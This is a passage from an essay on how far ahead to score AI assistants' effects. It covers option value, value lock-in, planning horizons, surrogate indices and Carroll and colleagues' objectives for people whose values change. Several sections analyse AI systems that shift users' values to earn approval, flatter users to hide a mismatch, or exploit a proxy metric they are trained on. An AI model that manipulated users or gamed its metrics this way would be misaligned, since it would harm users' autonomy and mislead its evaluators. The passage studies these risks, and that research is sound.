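Penalising irreversible changes makes more sense if we expect to learn more later. Turner and colleagues justify their method by arguing that designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later, and that the correction is useless if the agent has already done permanent damage. Economists had already applied the same idea to land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed that preserving a wilderness has an extra value if developing it is irreversible and we may later learn what it is worth. They called this quasi-option value, a form of option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year.

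Suppose acting now gives 1 in the first period, then +4 or −4 in the second with equal probability. If we wait, we get 0 in the first period, but we find out before the second which outcome acting would bring, and we act only if it is +4.

- Acting now is worth 1 + ½ × 4 + ½ × (−4) = 1.
- Waiting is worth 0 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

Waiting is better, but the score will show this only if it accounts for what we learn by waiting. If we assume that we'll know no more in the second period than we do now, acting later and never acting both have an expected value of 0. Waiting is then worth 0, while acting now is worth 1.

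A longer horizon doesn't correct this mistake. If the second-period outcome repeats for ten periods, acting now is still worth 1, because the good and bad outcomes cancel in every period. Waiting is worth 20 with learning but still 0 without it, so an evaluator who ignores learning could extend the horizon to a century and still recommend acting now.

The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Irreversibility is necessary here because if we could stop after the first period, acting now would be worth 1 plus the better of each outcome and 0, or 3 in total. The student's decision meets all three conditions. Nobody can take back a report of cheating, and the student may understand the situation much better after talking to the friend. Advice to talk first may therefore be worth more than the best immediate verdict, even if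 neither option looks better on today's information.

Learning also has to be possible without acting. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the decision. If the student could discover the friend's reaction only by filing the report, waiting would not reveal it. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, uncertainty and irreversibility favour delay in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade satisfaction at one date for satisfaction at another.

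Discounting reduces option value because the benefits of learning come later. With a discount factor of γ for the second period, waiting is worth 2γ and acting now is still worth 1, so waiting is better only if γ is above 0.5. The threshold rises if we have to learn several things before deciding.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, found a similar effect in simulations. They compared a planner that seeks only reward with one that also gets credit for reducing its uncertainty. In one task, the planner must diagnose which of four conditions a patient has, and it can run tests that are 80% accurate before committing to an answer. Each test subtracts 1 from the reward, a correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 50.

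| Discount factor γ | Tests, with credit for information | Correct | Tests, reward only | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 86% | 5.9 | 88% |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 89% | 6.0 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 97% | 5.8 | 90% |
| 1 | 9.7 | 97% | 5.8 | 90% |

At γ = 0.95 and below, the credit for information made almost no difference. In a second task, where the planner inspects four options before choosing one, the information-seeking planner led by 22 percentage points at γ = 0.99 but had no lead at 0.95. In a third task with only one kind of test, both planners did well at every γ. Only the results from this third task support the statement in Cooper and Velasquez's main text that performance is robust to discounting.

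Removing discounting entirely barely improved the reward-only planner's diagnoses, probably because it searched only three steps ahead. It modeled what it would learn from each test, but its search was too short to capture the benefit of a long series of tests. So a high γ was not enough by itself. These are small simulated tasks in which the patient's condition never changes, and the exact threshold for γ would be different in other settings.

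### Changes that people don't want to undo

Uncertainty about what people will want can also create option value. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that this uncertainty can be a strong reason to conserve things such as biodiversity, and that under certain conditions it has the same effect as a lower discount rate on future benefits. This argument needs care when an action can change what people want. If AI assistants leave people indifferent to forests, future people are less likely to want them, and the calculated option value of a forest falls. The loss of interest would then be treated as a reason to cut the forest down. An evaluator can avoid this by using the preferences people would have developed without the assistants, although these are hard to estimate.

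Reachability has a different problem when applied to values held. R(x; y) uses the best available way of getting back, so it measures whether someone could undo a change, not whether anyone will. Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her diet, could probably regain her concern for her health within weeks if a friend or doctor worked at it, so her change counts as easily reversible. But Alice is content and has no reason to look for help.

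To account for this, we can replace the best policy with what the changed person is likely to do. Suppose Alice could recover her old values in one week if she were determined to. At γ_r = 0.99 a week, R is 0.99 and the penalty is 0.01. If instead there is a 1% chance each week that something prompts her to reconsider, and she recovers at once when it does, R falls to about 0.50. If nothing ever prompts her to reconsider, R is 0 and the change is irreversible in practice, even though nothing prevents her from changing back.

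Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, found the same dependence on behaviour in physical changes. They train a function to increase over time along observed sequences of states, so a step that raises it sharply seldom happens in reverse. But if the observations come from someone who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, broken vases tend to come before intact ones, and breaking a vase no longer looks irreversible. Rahaman and colleagues therefore use observations of an agent that acts at random, since random actions rarely repair pottery. That is a reasonable standard for vases, but to judge whether a change in Alice's values is reversible, we need to know what Alice would do.

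The modified R only shows that a change is likely to last, not that it is harmful. For example, the loss of a craving for cigarettes can last, but most people who have given up smoking don't want the craving back.

### Value lock-in

A society's values can also become stuck. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "lock-in" for a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs is dominant and persistent, while the alternatives become marginal or disappear. This is broader than an assistant continuing to serve one person's original values, because people influence one another and AI systems learn from many people at once.

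*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everybody has a personal AI assistant that keeps a model of their values. The values that best suit the social environment drift as circumstances change. Users learn from experience and move towards these best values at rate w, but each assistant pulls its user back towards its model of the user's values with strength α. The assistant updates that model at rate λ.

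If the environment drifts at a steady speed, the assistant's model settles 1/λ steps behind the user. The assistant therefore holds the user back, and the user has to be further from the environment before learning is strong enough to compensate. The user ends up behind the environment by

(1 + α/λ) ÷ w steps.

At the model's default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps. It would be 20 steps with no influence from the assistant, and 120 with α = 0.5. Faster updating shortens the lag to 24 steps at α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when an assistant influences its user strongly but updates slowly.

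In one model, users can fall into a "trust trap". They use the assistant less when it no longer matches their values, but not when both they and the assistant have fallen behind changes in the world. User satisfaction can therefore stay high while the user's situation gets worse, and flattery that hides the mismatch makes the trap harder to escape. An evaluator who treats continued use as a sign of success would miss the problem.

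In one simulation, Tomašev and colleagues changed the environment abruptly at step 30 and followed two populations to step 150. The population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while the one with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants. The researchers describe the second population as trapped, but their equations for a single user imply that the gap always closes eventually if the user learns from experience at all. At the default values of λ and w, about 37% of the gap would remain after 120 steps at α = 0.5, compared with 6% at α = 0.1. A 150-step run is therefore too short to distinguish slow recovery from permanent lock-in. If the environment keeps changing, however, the lag never disappears.

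In the model, fitting in with one's society is a benefit. By that measure, an early opponent of slavery was badly adapted, and an assistant that helped that person keep their convictions would have done harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be morally necessary, and they don't present their measure of benefit as an ethical standard.

Values can also erode because an AI system behaves well. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a moral AI that limits what its user can do, which makes promises to cooperate credible. Conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate if others do, then start cooperating. But this gives selfish people a material advantage, so the proportion of conditional cooperators falls over time, and eventually nobody adopts the AI. A score covering only the early periods would include just the gain in cooperation. The result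 depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, cooperation can last without this erosion, although some outcomes in the model still favour selfish people.

Qiu and colleagues offer a mechanism by which lock-in could be truly permanent, at least for beliefs. In their model, many people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes their own noisy observations and also consults the AI, which forms its view from what people tell it. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own opinions twice, and the AI then learns from the inflated confidence. With N − 1 people, the group is certain to miss the truth if

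(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, on a scale where 1 means as much as one's own view. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough. Above the threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a constant rate, so new observations eventually make no difference. Below it, everyone converges on the truth. In a larger group people may trust each source less, so size alone doesn't guarantee lock-in, and fact-checking or independent evidence could also break the loop.

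In one simulation, 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The simulated people consulted an authority that, unknown to them, drew its views from the group. Their opinions converged near one end of the range on all four topics. This shows how language models behave when told to trust an authority, but real people may be more stubborn.

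The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in a year of messages from about 167,000 users of OpenAI's models. Diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version of a model replaced the old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Other things may have changed around the same dates, and they call the evidence preliminary.

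A fall in diversity is also much weaker than lock-in. People whose values haven't changed may mention fewer moral concepts because they have started using a chatbot for other purposes. Even if the loss were real, researchers would have to see whether diversity recovered after people stopped using the chatbot to know if it was permanent, and a year of messages to the chatbot can't show that.

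## How far ahead effects can be predicted

A score can include a late effect only if someone has predicted it or waited to observe it. Predictions usually get less accurate the further ahead they extend. This can be a good reason to shorten the horizon a system plans with, but it is a much weaker reason to shorten the horizon of the score.

### Planning with a poor model

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate two discount factors. The evaluation factor, γ, is part of the goal and sets how much later rewards matter. The system uses the planning factor, here called g, only to work out what to do. With a perfect model of the world, setting g equal to γ gives the best plan. But if the system has estimated its model from limited data, a smaller g can produce a better plan, even when we judge the plan by γ.

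Planning further ahead increases the risk of overfitting, which means tailoring a plan to accidents in the data. With a discount factor (g) of 0, the system ignores future rewards and picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in its predictions of what happens next can't affect its choice. As g rises, more policies could come out best under some model of the world, which makes it more likely that the chosen policy looks good only because the system's model is wrong.

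Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate Jiang and colleagues' upper limit on the loss from planning this way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

R(γ − g) / ((1−γ)(1−g)) + (2R / (1−g)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n).

Here R is the largest reward in one step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is how many times the system has observed each action in each state, and Π is the number of policies that could be best at g.

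The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon. It equals R times the gap between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−g), so it falls to zero as g rises to γ. The second term is the loss from errors in the model, which shrinks with more data. It grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon, because a longer plan includes more badly predicted steps and more reward depends on each. The table uses S = 10, A = 2, R = 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and Arumugam and colleagues' estimate of Π, which rises gradually from 1 to about 20.

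| Planning factor g | Short-sightedness | Model error, n = 10,000 | Total | Model error, n = 1,000,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.04 | 99.0 | 0.004 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.2 | 98.2 | 0.02 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 4.7 | 94.7 | 0.5 | 90.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 475 | 475 | 47 | 47 |

With more data, the lowest total moves from g = 0.9 to g = 0.99. But no policy can lose more than 100 in this setting, so most of these limits guarantee almost nothing. The formula explains why the best g rises with the amount of data, but it isn't useful for choosing g. Arumugam and colleagues write that it favours the full horizon above 900,000 samples and g = 0 below 50,000. With these inputs, it does favour the full horizon above 900,000, but it favours g = 0 only below roughly 100.

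Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor γ of 0.99. The system learned each world from 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random steps, then planned with a discount factor g between 0 and 0.99. An intermediate g worked best, and the best g rose with the amount of data. Even with 50 trajectories, the best g averaged less than about 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of about three steps, compared with a true effective horizon of 100. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. They got a very similar improvement without shortening the horizon, by having the system plan as though some of its actions would be random. Shortening the horizon is therefore only one way to keep a system from relying too heavily on a bad model when it plans.

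A model's short-term accuracy may not show how far ahead it can plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, a 2026 reproduction study, compared three versions of a model that predicts how a simulated environment changes. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst of the three for long plans. The versions also differed in other ways, and three are too few to establish why this happened.

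In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the evaluation discount factor γ stayed at 0.99, so the scores still included distant rewards that the planner ignored. Their result therefore doesn't support scoring the student's assistant over two weeks instead of six. An assistant that understands students poorly may do best with simple, short plans, but the evaluator should still check what happened in the sixth week.

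### Uncertain effects and noisy estimates

An evaluator who counts an effect in the sixth week for less because the forecast is uncertain is confusing two claims, only one of which is true.

Uncertainty about an effect does not in itself make the effect smaller in expectation. An effect that is equally likely to be 0 or −0.2 has an expected size of −0.1, the same as one that is certain to be −0.1. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* gives an example in which uncertainty grows without limit and the expected effect stays the same. Suppose the quality of a society's moral values goes up or down at random, with equal chances in each period. Moving the society from 2 to 3 raises its expected level by one step at every later date, even though forecasts of the level become less precise over time. The effect would fade only if values tended to return to some norm. If 5% of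 the gap between the society's level and that norm closed each year, 36% of the effect would be left after 20 years.

The true claim is that we should shrink a noisy estimate towards what we expected beforehand. Suppose that in similar cases the true effect varies around its average with a standard deviation of τ, and that forecasts miss the true effect with a standard deviation of σ. The forecasts then vary for both reasons, with a total variance of τ² + σ², and only the share τ²/(τ² + σ²) reflects real differences between cases. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve and the errors are unbiased, that share is the weight the forecast deserves:

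best estimate = prior expectation + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (forecast − prior expectation).

With τ = 1, the weights for three sizes of error are as follows.

| Forecast error σ | Weight | Forecast −2, prior expectation 0 | Forecast 0, prior expectation −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Discounting always moves an effect towards zero, whereas shrinkage moves it towards the prior expectation. In the last column, for example, advice of a certain kind usually does late harm of 1, so we should still expect a harm of 0.9 after an unreliable forecast of no harm.

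Shrinking forecasts toward a prior expectation of zero can look like discounting when errors grow with the delay. If the error variance σ² is a quarter of the delay in weeks, the weight is 0.8 after one week, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after 36. No constant discount factor fits all three weights. A γ of 0.8 matches the first but would give 0.41 after four weeks and 0.0003 after 36. An evaluator who shrinks the forecasts and then also discounts because the future is hard to predict counts the same uncertainty twice.

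Shrinkage can also make longer plans worthwhile. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) study a system that faces a series of similar tasks and combines its observations of the current task with the average from earlier ones. After many tasks, the weight on the current observations has the form above, where τ is the variation between tasks and the error variance is 1/m for m observations. When they gave the system the true average and let it rely more heavily on that average, its losses fell and its best planning horizon grew.

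### Epistemic discount rates

Sometimes there is good reason to expect an action to have less effect the further ahead we look. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) estimates the value of scientific research, assuming a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being informative. Clancy also assumes that after such a change, the policy being evaluated makes no difference to how well off people can expect to be. Benefits t years away therefore get a weight of 0.98^t, although Clancy doesn't regard future people's well-being as less important. The 2% is an epistemic discount rate, which reflects the limits of what we can know.

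The 2% annual rate combines a 1.6% chance of AI that transforms society, 0.3% for a major economic break and 0.08% for extinction from other causes. It gives an effective horizon of 50 years, compared with about 260 years without the AI component. The AI component comes from a panel whose members put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%, so anyone using the rate should update it first.

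The method assumes that the action makes no expected difference after the break. This is plausible for a research grant, but less so for an action that changes what people value, because people would carry their values into the new era. Clancy drops the assumption when modelling the risk that science leads to extinction.

### The cluelessness argument

A more radical view is that we have no idea whether an action's effects are good or bad overall. G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody acting rationally would rely on "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most". In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman turned this kind of ignorance into an objection to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. The argument goes roughly like this:

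1. Whether an action is right depends on all its effects, however late they come.
2. Even trivial actions affect who meets whom, and so who is born, and these differences multiply over the generations. Most of an action's effects therefore lie in the distant future.
3. We can't predict those effects.
4. So we can't know whether the action is right, and consequentialism can't guide us.

A score with an endless horizon accepts the first premise, and a score with a cut-off rejects it.

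The usual reply is that we can act on expected effects without knowing the actual ones. Helping a student might lead, through a chance meeting, to the birth of a tyrant. But refusing to help might too, and we have no reason to think either choice is more likely to do so. The two possibilities cancel out, leaving the effects we can foresee.

Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that this reply works for chance meetings, which she called simple cluelessness, but not for complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions. Assistants that settle moral dilemmas might weaken people's judgement over several generations, or they might spread better arguments than people would have found alone. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so they may not cancel out. One evaluator could assign probabilities to them, but another could reasonably choose different ones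 and reach the opposite verdict.

Some philosophers respond by using a range of probabilities instead of a single number. An action may then be better under some of these probabilities and worse under others. The shrinkage formula gives no single answer because there is no single prior expectation to shrink towards. A cut-off gives an answer, but only by treating the net late effect as exactly zero, and in complex cases we have no particular reason to believe it is zero.

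### When the far future still dominates

Tarsney asks the narrower question of whether the size of the future makes up for how hard it is to influence, assuming we can assign precise probabilities and want to maximise expected well-being.

The test case is a choice between two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Spending it on humanity's survival would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To estimate the increase, Tarsney assumes that all of humanity's work over that period could raise the chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

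The benefit lasts until something cancels it. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or another intelligent species might have replaced us if we had died out. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the benefit is still there after t years is e^(−rt), so r acts as a discount rate. Suppose humanity stays on Earth and goes on producing 6 billion years of healthy life annually. The expected benefit is then about

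p × 6 billion ÷ r.

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 0.000000012, which means the benefit must last at least 83 million years on average. If humanity instead spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of inhabited stars grows roughly with the cube of time. In that case, r only has to be below 0.000135, which means the benefit must last at least about 7,400 years on average, and dividing r by ten can multiply the expected benefit by as much as 10,000.

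Tarsney chose most of these inputs to be unfavourable to the far future. With p = 10⁻¹⁰ and a hundred times as much well-being on Earth, the threshold for an Earth-bound humanity rises to 0.006, or about 170 years.

Uncertainty about r also favours the far future, for the same reason that low rates dominate Weitzman's averages. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles other stars and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million. These possibilities alone make the expected benefit about 47 times that of the public health programmes.

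But almost all of that benefit depends on a one-in-a-million scenario in which the money then has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference. Many people think it is fanatical to let such tiny probabilities decide what to do, and someone who ignored them would choose public health. Tarsney takes this worry seriously and concludes that the case for prioritising the far future holds only if the facts are more favourable or we tolerate fanaticism. A reviewer also disputed the probabilities, suggesting that the most extravagant scenarios, with very fast space travel and vast simulated populations powered by stars, might deserve a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney replied that such a low figure was overconfident because the technologies look feasible, but admitted that these judgements are partly subjective.

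The most useful part of Tarsney's model for effects on values is r, the yearly rate at which later events cancel an action's effect. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for changes in social values than for preventing extinction, because later generations can undo such changes or would have made them anyway. If r is 1% a year, the effect lasts a century on average. Value lock-in would lower r, so whether an evaluator needs a horizon of decades or millennia depends largely on how likely lock-in is.

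### How good long-range forecasts are

The evidence on forecasting is discouraging but thin. Tarsney cites Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic experts, whose accuracy fell towards chance within about five years but stayed above it. Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-term technology forecasts succeed less often than random guesses. A 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser found that old forecasts are often too vague to mark as right or wrong, and that it is hard to tell how difficult they were to make. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so nobody can measure σ at that distance.

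Most of these forecasts concern events, but a score depends on the difference an action makes. That difference can be predictable even when the events are not. In Tarsney's example, values change randomly, so their level is unpredictable, but the effect of a push is known. A 2023 study by Rhys, which Clancy describes, is therefore more relevant, because it asked people to forecast the effects of economic development programmes after two to nine years. The best guesses of academics who studied such programmes were no more accurate than those of superforecasters, generalists with a good record on short-term questions. The superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the true effect, which is the skill an evaluator needs to set σ.

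Experts can also disagree widely after hearing each other's arguments. In a forecasting tournament that Clancy uses, superforecasters and biosecurity specialists debated the risks from engineered diseases. The specialists' final forecasts still implied a yearly extinction risk more than a hundred times higher than the superforecasters' did.

Changes in the values people hold are also hard to forecast, and language models have had mixed results. The General Social Survey has asked Americans about subjects such as abortion and same-sex relationships since 1972, so researchers can hide the later answers and ask a model to predict them. On past surveys, language models did about twice as well as simple extrapolation, but they may have seen the results in training. GPT‑4o also forecast the 2024 survey, which took place after its training. It predicted that attitudes would keep becoming more liberal,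 but they became less liberal, especially among Republicans and young adults. This was only one survey, and newer models may do better than GPT‑4o, which is now old. Even an accurate forecast of the trend wouldn't show how much of it an AI system had caused.

### The surrogate index

An evaluator who can't wait for a late effect can sometimes estimate it from early measurements. Cancer researchers, for instance, use tumour size to stand in for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measurements in three steps:

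1. Take older data that record both early and late outcomes, and fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones and from people's background.
2. Run an experiment and measure only the early outcomes, both for people who receive the treatment and for people who don't.
3. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated late effect.

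Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. Unconfoundedness requires that nothing hidden affects both who gets the treatment and their outcomes, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy requires that, once we know people's early outcomes and background, knowing who got the treatment does not help predict the late outcome. Comparability requires that early and late outcomes have the same relationship in the experiment as in the older data. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives the example of price discounts. Their effect on how long customers stay can be predicted only if the discounts work through something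 visible early on, such as how much content people consume.

The method fails if the action changes the link between early and late outcomes. Suppose students used to work through their dilemmas with a teacher, and those who felt 0.3 better after one week were typically still 0.2 better after six. The assistant's verdict also produces +0.3 in the first week, so the index predicts +0.2 after six weeks, but the true figure is −0.2. Students in the older data felt relief because they had reached their own view, whereas the verdict gives relief without that. Surrogacy fails here because the verdict does harm that the first week's relief doesn't reflect. The evaluator might repair the index by also measuring, after a week, whether students can explain their decision, but only if the older data include that measurement. Comparability could also fail, for example if friends have become less forgiving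 of decisions that came from an AI.

Unmeasured causes can bias the index even when the whole effect passes through the early outcomes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change makes users more engaged in the short term but less likely to stay in the long term. If an unmeasured trait, such as enthusiasm for the product, makes people both more engaged and more likely to stay, the older data exaggerate how much extra engagement makes people stay. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) reports a clear violation of surrogacy in real data.

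Companies often use a simpler method, which is to multiply a short-term effect by a conversion factor. Practitioners also call this a "surrogate index", according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). Treating thumbs-up ratings as a measure of lasting benefit is the same method with a factor of one. Training a system on any such index makes the index's predictions more likely to fail, because it also rewards actions that break the link between the index and the late outcome.

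An evaluator can check an index by following a random sample of people for the full period and comparing their outcomes with the index's predictions. The check needs to be repeated if the system's behaviour changes, because an index that works for an assistant that asks questions may fail for one that gives verdicts.

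## Whose values judge when values change

Even a perfect forecast of the student's satisfaction next year wouldn't settle whether the assistant served the student well, because the student's values may have changed since asking for help. A longer horizon therefore brings in later versions of the student as well as later effects, and those versions may judge the same action differently.

If the student stops caring about independent views in the fourth week, the six weeks are worth −0.2 by the earlier standards and +0.3 by the later ones, under which only the first week's relief counts. If the student rates the whole six weeks once in each of those weeks, three ratings of −0.2 and three of +0.3 average +0.05. If the student then keeps rating the same six weeks and nothing more happens, the average reaches +0.18 after twelve weekly ratings and +0.27 after a year. The average rises only because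 a growing share of the ratings come from a student who no longer minds, while the advice and its effects stay the same.

### A model in which values can change

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Instead of the standard model's single reward function for every step, theirs gives a person different "cognitive states", each with its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person between these states. A cognitive state covers everything in the person that affects their ratings, including beliefs, moods and values. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count it as a relevant change when someone who has just eaten no longer wants breakfast, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate such cases from changes in values.

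When each version of a person has its own reward function, one version can rate what happens to another. For example, Bob uses a recommender system that can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him with his ordinary views or returns him to them. Each version of Bob rates the two actions as follows, regardless of which version experiences them.

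| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | +100 |

Ordinary Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while believing Bob always wants to see them. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Learning more about Bob wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because the designer in this model already knows all his ratings and still has to decide which version of Bob should rate each step.

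### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, or rules for making that decision. Five specify which values to judge by, and three restrict what the system may do or count.

Judging everything by a person's initial values can give a system reason to preserve those values, even though it seems to remove any reason to change them by not rewarding a change. If Bob was already a believer when the developer learned his values, the system does best by keeping him one and pulling him back if he begins to doubt. Similarly, a therapy chatbot would encourage a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking if the patient approved of them at the start. Relearning the values periodically may not help, because a person whose values the system has held in place will express the same ones again.

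Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closer to judging each step by the values the person holds at the time. Under this objective, leaving Bob alone for six steps scores 60. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 once and then +100 five times, or 400 in total, so the objective rewards making people easier to please. It can even give a higher score to actions that every version of the person opposes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person rates doing nothing at 5 and an intervention at 0. After the intervention, the same person rates doing nothing at 25 and intervening at 20. Both versions of the person want the system to do nothing, but over ten steps doing nothing scores 50, while intervening at every step except the last scores 185.

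Judging an action by a person's final values has the advantage of hindsight, since people often understand their choices better afterwards. Training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. But this approach ignores any objections the person had earlier. A system that converts Bob gets his approval, and the assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her diet gets hers.

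A designer can instead use the values the person would have had at each date if the system had done nothing. This allows for values that develop over time, and the system gains nothing by changing people so that they approve of its actions. However, it also gets no credit for helping people reach better values than they would have reached without it.

Finally, the designer can choose one set of values as the correct one. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. A poor choice of values will produce a poor objective. Nobody can put a real person into that ideal state and ask what they want, so designers have to rely on their own moral views.

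The simplest restriction is to count only the current step, as the person rates it at that moment. The system then has no incentive to change someone to earn later rewards, but influence that raises the immediate rating, such as flattery, still scores well. A stricter rule forbids influence on values altogether. The system may serve people's current values only through policies under which those values develop exactly as they would have without the system. A tutor or a therapy chatbot could hardly operate under this rule, because much of its purpose is to change how people think.

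The remaining objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, requires every version of the person to rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. The system could still help Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, because the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think either career is better than staying stuck. But the more the versions disagree, the fewer policies pass, and often only inaction is left.

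Requiring unanimity can also permit influence that leaves a person worse off by their own rating. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so an assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough to aim for three. The plan passes ParetoUD, since every version of Charlie thinks two units are better than one. Yet Charlie's rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries about dehydration. The rule takes into account how each version of him compares outcomes, but not whether he would rather avoid becoming the anxious version. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly rate a change from one set of values to another.

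### The would-be poet

In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life and rate each step of it at −10. Suppose a step is a year, Derek would have rated the same year at +10 before this change, and he rates an ordinary year at 0 both before and after. Ten years as a poet are then worth +100 by the values he has when the assistant acts, and −100 by the values he has while living them.

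The table shows the policy Carroll and colleagues found to be best under each objective, starting from the ordinary Bob and from the ambitious Derek. Where several policies tie, they list the least desirable one.

| Objective | Show Bob conspiracy theories? | Encourage Derek to be a poet? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial values | No | Yes |
| Current values | Yes | No |
| Final values | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
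| Values without the system | No | Yes |
| Values the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Current step only | No | Yes |
| No influence | No | No |
| Every version agrees (ParetoUD) | No | No |

Scoring by initial values protects Bob but keeps Derek in a life he dislikes, for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. Scoring by the values Derek would have had without the assistant gives the same result, because he would have stayed ambitious. Under final values, the assistant encourages Derek until the last step and then stops, presumably because his ambition returns and he looks back with approval on his years as a poet.

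Only the two most cautious objectives avoid both bad outcomes, and they do so by recommending inaction, which isn't always right either. Suppose Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has some energy, she rates nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. A rule that uses only the numbers can't do this, because Bob's numbers are the same as Diana's, so it must either nudge Diana and convert Bob or leave both alone.

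This is a stronger argument than the list of individual failures, because a cleverer formula cannot resolve the problem. One could object that better questions would produce different ratings, since a tired person rarely hates a nudge as much as Bob hates the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that methods for learning people's ratings could easily produce similar numbers in both cases. Their tiny examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real users.

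### Past, present and future selves

In his original example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that he wanted for years to be a poet but no longer does. While he had the desire, he wanted to be a poet whether or not the desire lasted. Parfit used such cases against the view that a rational person should give equal weight to their desires at all times. On that view, a strong enough past desire would give him a reason to write poems now, which few people would accept.

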